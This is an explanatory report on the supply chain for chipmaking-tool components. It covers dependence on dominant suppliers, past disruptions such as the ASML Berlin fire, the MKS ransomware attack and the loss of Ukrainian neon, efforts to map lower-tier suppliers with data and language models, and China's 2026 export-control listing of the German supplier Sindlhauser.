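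But the other builder would need the same parts. Ichor's customers often tell it which supplier's components to use. If they specify a HORIBA flow controller, both builders have to buy it from HORIBA. Having two builders protects a toolmaker against a fire at one of them, but not against a shortage of flow controllers. Ichor is trying to reduce this dependence with its own flow controller, which it says responds in under a tenth of a second. Ichor still has to persuade toolmakers to accept the part.

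### Why switching takes so long

Two flow controllers can meet the same specification and still give different results. If one opens 50 milliseconds later than the other in a step that lasts a second, the wafer gets 5% less gas. The engineer who wrote the recipe may have adjusted the time or the power to suit the first controller without measuring that delay. In a recipe that repeats the step a hundred times, the error can add up and make the hole the wrong depth.

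Toolmakers and chipmakers check for such differences during qualification. The toolmaker tests the new part on a bench, then fits it to a machine, etches or coats test wafers and checks them for depth, evenness and particles. The chipmaker then runs some wafers with the new part and some with the old and compares the finished chips. These wafers take months to finish, which helps to explain Barbarini's estimate of 6 to 18 months for qualification. Each chipmaker has to qualify the part for its own recipes.

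Changing factories can also cause problems. Ultra Clean says customers sometimes stop it from moving production to a cheaper region, even while they press it to cut prices.

Toolmakers also have little reason to qualify a second supplier early. Ichor says that a toolmaker often buys a designed-in part from only one supplier for 18 to 24 months, until it has sold enough machines to consider adding another.

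The times below are rough estimates that assume the new supplier has a suitable product and spare capacity. The times are longest for parts that directly affect the plasma or the wafer. The market shares are the companies' own estimates.

| Part | Function | Leading makers | Realistic time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass flow controller | Meters each gas | HORIBA (Japan, about 60% in 2025), Fujikin (Japan), MKS (US) | 6–18 months |
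| Vacuum valve | Admits wafers, controls pressure | VAT (Switzerland, about 70% in 2025), MKS (US) | 6–18 months |
| RF generator and matching network | Power the plasma | Advanced Energy, MKS (US), Comet (Switzerland), Daihen (Japan) | 12–18 months |
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds and cools the wafer | NGK, Shinko, Toto, Kyocera (Japan) | 12–24 months, including a new design |
| Ceramic and quartz linings | Protect the chamber | CoorsTek (US), Kyocera (Japan), Heraeus (Germany) | 6–12 months |
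| Seals | Keep air out | Makers of Kalrez and Chemraz (US) | 6–12 months |
| Dry pump | Removes gas | Edwards (UK), Ebara (Japan) | 6–12 months |
| Abatement system | Makes waste gas safe | Edwards (UK), Ebara (Japan), DAS (Germany) | 6–12 months |
| Gas panel assembly | Combines the gas-line parts | Ultra Clean, Ichor (US), Fujikin (Japan) | 6–12 months |

### When the biggest maker fails

It is doubtful that the rivals of HORIBA and VAT have enough spare capacity to replace them. If HORIBA stopped production, its rivals, which together have about 40% of the market, would have to make two and a half times as many flow controllers. If VAT stopped, its rivals would have to more than triple their output of valves. VAT says it can raise its own production by at least 30% from one quarter to the next. If the rivals grew by 30% a quarter, HORIBA's would need about ten months to fill the gap and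 VAT's about fourteen, with qualification going on at the same time. They might well be slower, because they would all be looking for skilled workers and materials at once.

Stocks would probably not last that long. Ichor carries very little inventory and relies on its suppliers to deliver parts as it needs them. VAT reports that its customers ran down their stocks and began to refill them only in late 2025. A complete stoppage at HORIBA or VAT would therefore create a temporary chokepoint for new etch and deposition machines, whereas the effects of losing Zeiss would have no such time limit. For the other parts, the risk depends mainly on whether the toolmaker has already qualified a second supplier.

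Several of these companies are adding factories abroad, which makes each of them less vulnerable to a disaster at home, but many have chosen Malaysia. HORIBA planned to start making flow controllers in the state of Kedah in January 2026. VAT has built a second plant in neighbouring Penang, where Comet is finishing a factory that will more than double its production capacity. MKS also has a large new factory in Malaysia, and Ichor makes welded parts for gas panels there. A long power cut or a trade dispute involving Malaysia could now interrupt the supply of flow controllers, valves and power equipment at the same time.

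## What happens when a supplier stops delivering?

Fires, a cyberattack and a war have each stopped a supplier to the chip industry in recent years. None of these stoppages delayed toolmakers or fabs for more than a few months. The shortages of ordinary parts in 2021 and 2022 lasted longer and affected every large toolmaker, and another shortage began in 2026.

### The fire in Berlin

On the night of 2 January 2022, a cleaning system caught fire at the Berlin factory where ASML makes the clamps for its EUV machines. The fire covered about 200 square metres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Despite significant damage, Berlin fire won't impact 2022 output*, and firefighters put it out within a couple of hours. It reached less than 1% of the factory floor, which the market-research firm TrendForce put at 32,000 square metres, according to EMSNow's *Fire at ASML's Berlin Plant May Impact EUV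 Optical Component Supply*.

By 7 January ASML had restarted production of DUV parts, but it was still working out how to recover the damaged part of the clamp area. Less than two weeks later it said the fire would not significantly affect its output for the year. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, credited staff in Berlin, Veldhoven and Wilton, which leaves unclear how much repairs and stocks each helped.

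Shilov's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* reported that ASML planned to make 55 EUV machines in 2022, and ASML shipped 54, so the forecast held. It booked revenue for only 40 of them that year, mainly because it was shipping machines before it had finished testing them, and it counts such a sale only once the customer has accepted the machine. ASML's *Q4 2022 financial results* show that an insurance payment for the fire helped lift its profit margin in the last quarter.

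This is reassuring about a fire in one workshop, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the whole factory were lost. The Berlin site keeps few finished parts, so unless there is a large stock of clamps in Veldhoven, a fire that closed the site would soon stop EUV production.

### Why a fire at Prodrive did more harm

An earlier fire at a much less specialised supplier cost ASML more. Prodrive, a Dutch company that makes electronic modules, lost part of its production capacity and some of its stock in the fire on 1 December 2018. ASML helped Prodrive restart and looked for other sources of the missing components (ASML, 2018). It still expected the fire to delay about €300 million of sales from the first quarter of 2019, most of which it expected to recover in the second.

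The modules took about three months to make. The fire had destroyed the half-finished modules and part of the stock that could have covered those months. Prodrive wrote off €71 million and caught up during the first half of 2019, according to Roos in *Prodrive on fire despite fire*.

### The attack on MKS

MKS, which makes flow controllers, power supplies and many other parts for plasma tools, found ransomware on its systems on 3 February 2023. Manufacturing Dive reports that the company then struggled to process orders, ship products and service equipment in its vacuum and photonics divisions. Ten days later it was still restoring the affected sites, according to the filings in Board Cybersecurity's *2023-02-06 MKS INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2023). All its operations were running again by 3 May (MKS Instruments, 2023).

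MKS had expected sales of about $1 billion that quarter and warned that the attack would cost it at least $200 million. Sales came to $794 million, but MKS attributed only about $160 million of the shortfall to the attack and the rest to weaker demand. It expected to make up most of the lost sales by the end of June.

In mid-February Applied Materials forecast sales of $6.4 billion for its next quarter, after subtracting $250 million for a cyberattack on a supplier. It did not name the supplier or confirm to The Record that it was MKS, though the timing leaves little doubt. Applied later reported sales of $6.63 billion, so either the attack reduced sales by less than it had expected or other sales made up for some of the loss.

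MKS's customers mostly had to wait for MKS to resume deliveries. Qualifying a new supplier would have taken too long, so a toolmaker could switch only to one it had already approved. Having factories in several countries is a common protection against fires and floods, but it does not help much against a cyberattack. If the factories all use the same ordering and shipping software, one attack can stop deliveries from all of them.

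### Half the world's neon

The neon in DUV lasers comes from steelworks, which collect some crude neon when they separate oxygen from air. A few specialist companies then purify it to 99.999%, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. Two of them, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped production after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Together they had supplied 45% to 54% of the neon used in chipmaking, according to *Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* (Alper, 2022).

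MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Crisis in Ukraine Spells More Trouble for Semiconductor Supply* warned that chip production "comes to an abrupt halt" without neon. That is true of a fab with no neon at all, but about half the world's supply was still available. Suppose a fab's stock would last S months at its normal rate of use. If its deliveries fall to a share d of normal and it cuts its purchases to a share u, the stock lasts

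$$T = \frac{S}{u - d}$$

With three months of neon in stock and half the usual deliveries, the fab can run for six months. If it also cuts its need for new neon by a quarter, it can run for a year. Such a cut is realistic because neon does not react with anything in the laser, so the fab can collect the old gas at each refill, clean it and reuse the neon.

Chipmakers said in March that they had enough neon for the time being, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine Halts Output of Neon Gas, Chip Production at Risk*, and no major chipmaker had to close a fab for lack of it. They used stocks, recycling and gas from other producers, many of them Chinese, though they paid far more for the gas. They had already had a warning in 2014, when Russia occupied Crimea and neon prices reportedly rose by more than 600% (DeCarlo and Goodman, *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*).

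Unlike Prodrive and MKS, Ingas did not recover within months, because the fighting destroyed much of Mariupol. The industry could do without Ingas because other companies made the same gas.

### When ordinary parts ran short

In 2021 and 2022 toolmakers could not get enough parts, even though no single supplier had failed. The scarce parts included valves, pumps, lenses, microcontrollers and engineering plastics, according to SemiMedia's *Nikkei* (2022). Typical waits grew from 3–4 months in 2019 to 10–12 months in 2021, and by April 2022 toolmakers were warning customers that some machines could take up to 18 months, according to Windows Central's *New report casts doubt over chip industry's ability to keep up*.

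Part of the problem was that chipmaking tools contain chips. Chipmakers had ordered more tools to end a worldwide chip shortage, and Electronic Design's *Applied Materials Says Chip Scarcity is Hitting Its Chipmaking Tools* describes toolmakers competing with other buyers for the chips they needed.

A tool needs thousands of parts, so small delays add up quickly. Imagine one with 1,000 parts that arrive independently of each other. If each has a 99.9% chance of being on time, the toolmaker has the full set on time in 37% of cases:

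$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.007$$

If the chance that each part arrives on time falls to 99.5%, the full set arrives on time in less than 1% of cases. Toolmakers keep stocks of parts to avoid this, but the stocks run down when everything is late for a year.

Sales of chipmaking equipment fell 5% between the last quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022 because toolmakers could not finish their machines, according to TechInsights' *Semiconductor Equipment Report*. BNN Bloomberg's *Applied Materials gives weak forecast as chip shortages persist* reports that Applied Materials' sales in the quarter that ended in spring 2022 were $6.25 billion, $110 million below projections but 12% higher than a year earlier.

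Lam Research admitted that it had been too optimistic about when its output would recover. It sent its own experts to work at key suppliers and got customers to help it qualify additional ones. The next quarter it had record sales of $4.6 billion, according to Counterpoint Research's *Lam Research Reports Record Revenue for Q2 2022 Despite Supply Chain Constraints*. Some of that growth probably came from machines that had been waiting for parts.

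### The shortage of 2026

Parts are scarce again, this time because the AI boom has led to the building of many new fabs. According to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, by late July 2026 the five largest toolmakers were taking 1.5 to 2 times as long as usual to deliver their main machines, or about a year for a machine that once took six months. The toolmakers had money and plans to expand, but their suppliers could not keep up. New capacity for high-precision parts takes two or three years to build, and many suppliers hesitated to invest so soon after the slump of 2023.

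Makers of test and inspection equipment are having trouble getting chips, as they did in 2022. *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch* (Wang, 2026) reported the problem in June. FPGAs are chips that buyers can reconfigure for their own purposes, and the wait for those used in inspection tools has grown from 8–10 weeks to as long as 52, according to Huxiu. Late parts forced one Korean toolmaker to postpone a delivery to Samsung by three months. Laser Tek, a Taiwanese maker of laser tools for chip packaging, also delayed some shipments, according to *Laser Tek says AI demand is driving orders* (Wang, 2026).

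In August, Rißka's *Fabrikausrüstung* reported waits of up to 24 months for some machines and accessories, and in September, Wang's *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (2026) gave a higher maximum for critical parts. These are extremes, and panic buying inflates them. When waits grow, chipmakers order earlier to secure a place in the queue, which makes the queue longer for everyone else. *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported that both companies were considering ordering earlier in July. Chipmakers may cancel some of these orders if demand weakens.

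Toolmakers are still growing fast. Applied's sales in the quarter it reported in November were $10.41 billion, up 53% from a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). The shortage is therefore slowing chipmakers' expansion but has not stopped it.

### Cheap parts, expensive machines

A toolmaker cannot sell an incomplete machine, so a missing part delays a sale worth far more than the part itself. Prodrive's sales to all its customers in 2018 were €196 million, or about €49 million a quarter. ASML expected to delay €300 million of sales, about six times what Prodrive would have lost in sales if it had delivered nothing to anyone for three months.

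The ratio at MKS may have been similar. The attack cost MKS about $160 million in sales to all its customers, and Applied alone expected to lose $250 million over roughly the same months. If a fifth of the missing deliveries were meant for Applied, a shortage of $32 million in parts delayed tools worth nearly eight times as much.

For a single part, the ratio can be much higher. The Korean toolmaker's contract with Samsung was worth more than 10 billion won, or roughly $7 million. Huxiu does not identify the late parts, but it reports that some processors for such equipment had tripled in price to 3 million won. Even at that price, one processor would be 0.03% of the contract's value. A toolmaker would gladly pay ten times the normal price for the last missing part, but that does not help if the supplier has none to sell.

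These sums exaggerate the toolmaker's loss, though, because most of the sales were only late. If money costs ASML 10% a year, receiving €300 million three months late costs it

$$€300\ \text{million} \times 0.10 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = €7.5\ \text{million}$$

plus whatever it spends on overtime and rush deliveries.

The chipmaker can lose much more. Suppose an EUV machine that handles 220 wafers an hour arrives 90 days late and would have run 80% of the time. In those 90 days it would have made about 380,000 exposures, enough for 19,000 finished wafers if each needs 20 EUV layers. At $18,000 a wafer, a plausible price for advanced chips, that is about $340 million in delayed sales, assuming the rest of the fab was ready. The chipmaker may eventually sell those wafers, but in a boom it could miss the months when prices are highest.

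### Could a stoppage last a year?

In the Berlin, Prodrive and MKS cases, each company kept its designs, skilled staff and at least some of its equipment. It had to repair a workshop or restore its computers, and its customers could wait. Half the neon supply survived. These cases count against predictions that any break in the supply chain will halt chipmaking. They probably overstate the harm from a typical stoppage, since companies rarely announce stoppages that their customers' stocks can cover.

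None of these disruptions stopped the only maker of a part from delivering for a year. A fire that destroyed the halls where Zeiss coats and measures its mirrors could do that, because Zeiss would have to rebuild equipment it partly designed itself. ASML's EUV machines brought in an average of €175 million each in 2022. At that price, a year without the 65 standard machines it planned for 2026 would delay more than €11 billion of sales, almost forty times as much as the Prodrive fire did.

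Even then, the EUV machines already in fabs would keep printing for a while, though more slowly as their collectors wore out. Chipmakers would have to decide which chips to make with the capacity they had left.

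## Why are the lower tiers hard to map?

Toolmakers know their direct suppliers well, but they often cannot tell who makes the parts and materials further down the supply chain. Many of the companies there are private and publish little, others do not name their customers, and trade statistics group their products with unrelated goods. Researchers have tried to map these tiers with market data and, more recently, with language models that read company websites, but their public maps mostly stop at the finished tool.

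### Companies that publish little

CoorsTek, the Coors family company that makes ceramic parts for plasma chambers, and Greene Tweed, which makes Chemraz seals, are both private, so American law does not require them to publish their sales. Germany requires even private companies to file accounts, so anyone can look up how much inventory ASML Berlin holds, but the accounts do not name its 300 or so suppliers.

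Listed companies' disclosures also leave gaps. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that accounts for a tenth or more of its sales, so Ichor and Ultra Clean report how much they sell to Lam and Applied. MKS has no customer that large, so its accounts reveal much less about who depends on it. The rule reveals most about suppliers that rely heavily on one toolmaker, and these often have the least power over it. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) reports that listed companies in China typically disclose only their main partners, such as their top five suppliers and customers, and that the disclosure system does not cover unlisted ones.

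Confidentiality agreements are common in the industry, and the contracts that contain them are usually secret too, so it is hard to tell whether a company that withholds details is legally bound to or is just being cautious. Zygo announced that ASML had nominated it for an award but did not say which parts it supplies, and Applied Materials lowered its sales forecast because of a cyberattack on a supplier it never named.

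### What customs records miss

Customs offices around the world share a system of six-digit product codes. One code, 8486.90, covers parts and accessories for machines that make chips or flat-panel displays, so it can include both an electrostatic chuck for a new etch tool and a metal bracket for an old one. Other parts fall under codes that aren't specific to chipmaking. A dry pump for a plasma chamber, for example, is classified as a vacuum pump, along with pumps for packaging food. Countries can add digits for finer detail, but they do this differently.

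These codes work better for whole machines. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, from the American policy group Silverado, uses trade data to study the tools China bought in 2023. For parts, the same data would show how much a country imported under a broad heading, but not which parts they were or which companies made them.

Some of the most important deliveries never pass through customs. Zeiss sends its optics from Germany to the Netherlands, and trade within the European Union needs no customs declaration. Public American shipping records name the sender and the receiver, but they cover only goods that arrive by sea, and delicate parts often travel by air. Companies can also ask the government to hide their names.

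Analysts combine such records with other evidence. *Supply Chain Edge*, from the trade-data company Panjiva, describes adding information from iFixit, a repair company that takes electronic devices apart. Teardowns work for phones, but an EUV machine costs well over €100 million and stays in its owner's fab, so outsiders have little chance to dismantle one. Even if they could, a label might identify the maker of a valve, but nothing on a ceramic plate would identify the source of its powder. Trumpf's 2013 patent application describes how to keep reflected light out of its laser, but patents don't list the companies that supply the parts.

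### One tier at a time

A toolmaker has contracts only with tier 1, so it depends on those companies to tell it about tier 2. ASML's inquiry about tin and other metals gives an idea of how much information gets lost on the way. Of the 317 suppliers it asked, 233 gave a valid answer, or 73.5%. If companies in every tier answered at that rate, the share of supply lines that ASML could trace through three tiers and through five would be

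$$0.735^3 \approx 0.40 \qquad\qquad 0.735^5 \approx 0.21$$

The real figures for most parts are probably lower. Companies have well-established forms for reporting metals that may finance armed conflict, but nothing comparable for ceramics or seals.

Companies that sell supply-chain monitoring also have difficulty mapping the lower tiers. Semantic Visions, one such company, says that most monitoring platforms claim to cover three tiers, while most routes from raw material to finished chip have five or more. It counts tiers from the chip designer, so for Nvidia, TSMC is in tier 1, ASML in tier 2 and Zeiss in tier 3. A three-tier map would therefore leave out Zeiss's suppliers. TechInsights sells data on subsystems to toolmakers that want to identify their key suppliers and find alternatives, which suggests that toolmakers' own records are not enough for this.

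Cheap parts are especially easy to overlook. About 630 of ASML's product suppliers are not on its "business-critical" list, and each receives an average of €2 million a year. ASML's criteria do not depend on price, so a cheap part from a sole source would make the list if ASML bought it directly. If a company further down the supply chain bought it instead, someone other than ASML would have to notice it. Market-research firms have little reason to study a product with worldwide sales of a few million euros, because few people would pay for the report. According to DQI, Barbarini of Yole Group lists high-purity ceramics and precision castings among the specialised materials and parts that toolmaking relies on, and sees the supply of some niche parts becoming less stable again.

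### Four suppliers and one ceramic plant

A toolmaker that buys a quarter of its electrostatic chucks from each of four rival firms could still depend on a single plant if all four buy the same ceramic there. If none of them has told the toolmaker, its supply would appear well protected.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent. It runs from nearly 0, for a market with countless tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The two tiers in this example score

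$$\text{chucks: } 4 \times 25^2 = 2{,}500 \qquad\qquad \text{ceramic: } 100^2 = 10{,}000$$

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. That number is four for the chucks and one for the ceramic.

The difference in risk is much larger. Suppose the ceramic plant and each of the four chuck makers have a 2% chance of a long stoppage in any year. If the chuck makers' problems are unrelated, the chance that all four stop in the same year is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. The chance that the ceramic plant stops all four is one in fifty.

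The toolmaker cannot detect the problem from its own purchases, because they look the same however its suppliers buy their ceramic:

| Where the four chuck makers buy their ceramic | Index for chucks | Index for ceramic | Chucks lost if the largest ceramic plant stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from a different plant | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25% |
| Three from one plant, one from another | 2,500 | 6,250 | 75% |
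| All from one plant | 2,500 | 10,000 | 100% |

Gas panels come close to this example in practice, since rival builders may all have to use HORIBA's flow controllers.

American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives an index of 2,030 for chip design software and 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor. For chipmaking equipment, it reports only that five firms hold 70% of the market. The index could be anywhere from 980, if the five are equal and the rest tiny, to about 4,900, if one firm has nearly all of the 70%.

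For some subsystems, the leader's market share is enough to calculate a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' market shares. HORIBA's 60% share of flow controllers means an index of at least 3,600, and VAT's 70% share of vacuum valves means at least 4,900. This calculation is rarely possible for the ceramics, crystals and powders that such companies buy, because nobody publishes the suppliers' market shares.

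A high index does not prove a chokepoint, which also depends on stocks and on how long replacement takes. But the toolmaker cannot ask about either until it knows about the shared plant.

### Maps that stop at the tool

The best-known public map is a 2021 study by Khan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers the whole chip industry, from design software to packaging. It rates countries on entire product categories, such as ion implanters or wafer inspection tools, mostly using 2019 data. Its table of market shares leaves out packaging materials and all fab materials except wafers because the data did not exist. Those materials add three times as much value as wafers do, by the study's estimate.

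The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* is an interactive map built from CSET's data. A July 2025 update added individual companies' market shares and replaced most of the older figures with 2024 ones, though some still date from 2019 or 2022. The documentation describes the map as a high-level guide for non-specialists and advises against using it to vet suppliers or locate production.

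Two of its rules matter for anyone looking for chokepoints. First, it assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so Cymer counts as Dutch although its factory is in San Diego. Second, its filter for market concentration counts countries rather than firms. A market split equally among four Japanese firms gets the darkest shade, while one split equally between two firms in different countries gets a lighter shade, even though its firm-level Herfindahl index is higher (5,000 versus 2,500). The filter is useful for studying export controls but can mislead someone assessing the risk of a factory fire.

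OECD's *The chip landscape* maps individual fabs, using data from SEMI and TechInsights. The Explorer also takes most of its data from TechInsights, so if the two maps agree, it may be because they share a source.

Commercial data reaches further down the supply chain. Yole Group's market monitor covers the subsystems, components and parts in wafer fabrication equipment and includes quarterly figures, but it is available only to paying customers. Sales figures for a class of parts, however detailed, also do not show which supplier made the ceramic in a particular manufacturer's chucks.

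### Rebuilding the network from websites

Suppliers like to advertise famous customers, so some links in the lower tiers are public if someone can find them. II-VI, for example, announced that it was making more diamond windows for Trumpf's lasers. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) collected such statements in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*. They began with 21,245 companies whose descriptions in a business database contained a word such as "semiconductor" or "wafer". About 8,500 had their own website. The researchers gathered 170 million archived pages from 2015 to 2025 and kept those that linked to another company on the list. They then used a language model to determine whether each page described a supplier, a partner or an owner. The resulting network contained just over 1,300 companies.

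The team compared the model's answers with pages that people had labelled. When the model reported a relationship, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 70% of the pages that described one. Most companies never mention their relationships online, so 70% is not the share of all relationships that the map contains.

A comparison with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, gives a better idea of what is missing. Among the companies that appear in both, Köse and colleagues found 1,692 supply links and S&P lists 3,031, but only 380 are the same. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a total of

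$$\frac{1{,}692 \times 3{,}031}{380} \approx 13{,}500\ \text{links}$$

The two sources together contain 4,343 links, about a third of the estimated total. The estimate is rough. It is probably too low because both sources favour well-known relationships, although false links and mismatched names inflate it.

Coverage is probably worse in the lower tiers. A company that says it makes ceramic powder or rubber, without mentioning chips, would not have appeared on the original list. The web archive even lacked TSMC, so the researchers had to add it separately. Their data on links between companies also leaves out volumes, so a supplier of screws counts as much as a supplier of mirrors.

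In China, Fukada and Mizuno ran web searches on 130,685 companies and had a language model read the short extracts in the results. For listed companies, this produced 9.3 times as many relationships as a standard database of company filings. In a test on 100 companies, reading the full pages raised the number of relationships per company from 35 to 697.

Some of these are probably not real trading links. Köse and colleagues cite countrywide tax records in which the average company has 30 to 50 links. Listed companies are larger than average, and Fukada and Mizuno also count partners and companies in the same group, but 697 is still very high. They grade each source by type, from official company websites down to forums, and state that the grade does not measure accuracy.

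To find the shared ceramic plant, a map would also need to record which product each link carries and which factory makes it. The car industry has a database, MarkLines, that lists the products. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) uses it to simulate disruptions, but only after sorting out records that mixed individual plants with their parent companies.

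An incomplete map can also exaggerate the danger. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) finds that an economy looks more fragile than it is when maps leave out small companies or show only each company's main suppliers. Suppose a chuck maker buys 90% of its ceramic from one plant and 10% from another. A map of main suppliers would omit the second plant, which has already passed qualification and is therefore the one the chuck maker would need in an emergency.

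### Should companies have to tell governments?

Governments admit that they lack this information. In October 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an 11-month investigation into chipmaking equipment, for which it obtained data from all five large toolmakers but not from their suppliers. The committee wanted to restrict exports of important components to China, and noted that toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. It recommended that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ask the industry which components were crucial, accept confidential answers and update the list every year. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill to widen American export controls, also calls for a review of components.

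The European Union is in a similar position. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) reports that an industry alliance set up under the first EU Chips Act divides the European chip industry into twelve clusters, one of which covers equipment. These clusters are far too coarse to show a single ceramic plant. Outside a crisis, the authorities rely heavily on companies to share information voluntarily, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*.

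In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act, which would include requests for information from companies in the supply chain. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for the proposal lists the authorities' lack of information on supply chains among five causes of Europe's problems with chips. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) points out that the Commission could have explained the limits of its own data in more detail.

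Companies have resisted such requests before. In 2021 the US government asked chipmakers for supply-chain data during the chip shortage. Taiwan's economy ministry replied that the island's chipmakers would not hand over trade secrets without their customers' consent, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Orgalim, a European industry association, opposes any mandatory supply-chain reporting in *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*.

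Their concern about secrets is reasonable, because a supplier list can show a rival how a product works and whom to approach for the same parts. A list of irreplaceable factories would also be a security risk. It would be valuable to hackers, saboteurs and foreign governments, including China's, which already learns about foreign supply chains from applications for its export licences. The attack on MKS showed how much damage hackers can cause by attacking the computers of a single well-placed supplier.

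These are stronger arguments against publishing the data than against giving it to a government in confidence. NIST, the US agency that handles applications for chip subsidies, says it may share applicants' data with other agencies, but that the Trade Secrets Act also binds their employees. The law reduces the risk of leaks, though sharing the data with more agencies creates more places it could be stolen from.

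Even with confidentiality, the House committee's plan would give a company a reason to describe its part as easy to replace. A company that calls its part crucial may lose its Chinese customers, because the same bureau would then restrict exports of the part. An agency that only wanted to prevent shortages might get more honest answers.

A toolmaker could also ask for less information. In the chuck example, it needs to know only that its four suppliers share a source, not the ceramic plant's name, prices or recipe. A trusted intermediary could compare the four firms' confidential supplier lists and report the overlap, provided that all four sent complete lists.

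## How do these suppliers depend on Chinese materials?

In July 2026 China stopped its exporters from selling sensitive materials to Sindlhauser, a small Bavarian company in ASML's supply chain. By October people familiar with the case feared that the company would have to close. It bought nearly all its rare earths from China. These 17 metals go into magnets, coatings and lasers. Parts throughout a chipmaking tool contain metals that China refines, but usually in such small amounts that a large company could stock enough for a year or more.

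### The Sindlhauser case

Sindlhauser Materials, based in Kempten, sells precision coatings, special metal parts and vacuum-coating materials, according to the Chinese news portal China.com (2026). On 24 July China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) put it on an export-control list with 13 other European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, the Lithuanian laser maker Ekspla and a Polish university. *China fügt 14 EU-Unternehmen zu Exportkontrollliste hinzu* (2026) reports that China was retaliating for EU sanctions against Russia that had hit 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong.

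The notice bars Chinese exporters from selling these organisations dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China controls many rare earths as dual-use goods. The notice also forbids anyone abroad to pass on such goods if they came from China. A Dutch trader that resold Chinese yttrium to Sindlhauser might be out of reach of Chinese courts, but could lose its own supply. Exporters can apply for an exception in special cases.

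Bloomberg reported on the company's troubles on 14 October, citing unnamed people familiar with the case. The Chinese news site Guancha retells that report at length in *欧盟找上中方* ("The EU approaches China", 2026). The company panicked at first, and for several weeks nobody knew whether it could keep operating. It had done almost nothing to find suppliers outside China. The German and Bavarian governments helped it look for such suppliers, for funding, and for ways to recycle the material it already had. Even so, Bloomberg's sources thought it could go out of business within months.

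European officials had been raising the case with China for weeks. On 8 and 9 October, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, met China's commerce minister in Beijing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). They discussed a swap, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. The EU would first lift its restrictions on one Chinese company accused of helping Russia, a step that needs the consent of every member state. China would then take Sindlhauser off its list.

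On 26 November the EU removed a Chinese company, Yusha Group, from its own sanctions list. Yusha is a textile maker from Hubei, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), and the EU had accused it of shipping Irish-made antennas to a Russian company under American sanctions. The timing fits the swap, but China's response did not mention Sindlhauser. The commerce ministry said it was assessing applications from EU companies that want to leave China's list, without naming any (Xinhua, *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list*, 2026). Sindlhauser was probably still waiting to be removed four months after it was listed.

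The danger to ASML is less clear. Guancha calls Sindlhauser a supplier to ASML, and Nieuws.nl's *EU onderhandelt met China over ASML-toeleverancier* (2026) calls it an important one, but neither identifies the parts or says whether another company could make them. In October ASML was looking for ways to build more machines than it had planned, so Sindlhauser's loss of Chinese materials had evidently not forced it to cut back. ASML may have had the parts in stock or another supplier for them, or the parts may matter less than the headlines suggest.

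### What a licence application gives away

Rheinmetall is an obvious target, but the company in Kempten is little known, and officials who worked on the case suspect that China identified it through export licence applications. A foreign company that wants controlled Chinese materials has to give details of its customers, explain where and how it will use the material, and send photographs of the final product. According to Guancha, China had been gathering such information for about a year and a half by October 2026, which would mean it started around the time of the first rare-earth licences in April 2025.

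This system works in the opposite direction from ASML's inquiry about tin, which started with its direct suppliers. China starts with the raw material, and a company that does not answer does not receive it. Each application links a material to the company that processes it and to that company's customer. If the customer also needs a licence for another material, its application can identify the next company in the chain. A photograph of the finished product may show which machine the part goes into.

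The method finds only supply lines that begin with a controlled Chinese material, so it would miss a supplier that uses none. An application also does not necessarily show whether the customer has another source. The officials are inferring how China found Sindlhauser, and China could also have found it through public sources such as company websites.

German companies have been sending these trade secrets to China without their government's knowledge. The German government has no comparable information because Western authorities rely mostly on companies' voluntary answers.

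### Does a swap reward the careless?

Some officials worry that delisting companies like Sindlhauser would make them less eager to find suppliers outside China. It could also encourage other companies to ask for the same help, and each time the EU would have to give up a restriction it had imposed because of the war in Ukraine. If China can get a Chinese company off a European list by listing a small supplier, it also has a reason to list another.

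Suppose a small supplier could avoid Chinese material for an extra €200,000 a year. It is worth €5 million, and each year there is a 2% chance that China cuts it off and it fails. Its expected loss is

$$0.02 \times €5\ \text{million} = €100{,}000\ \text{a year}$$

so it saves money by taking the risk. If it expects governments to rescue it half the time, the expected loss falls to €50,000, and the case for diversifying gets weaker still. The officials are right about the direction of the effect. But in this example the company would not have diversified anyway.

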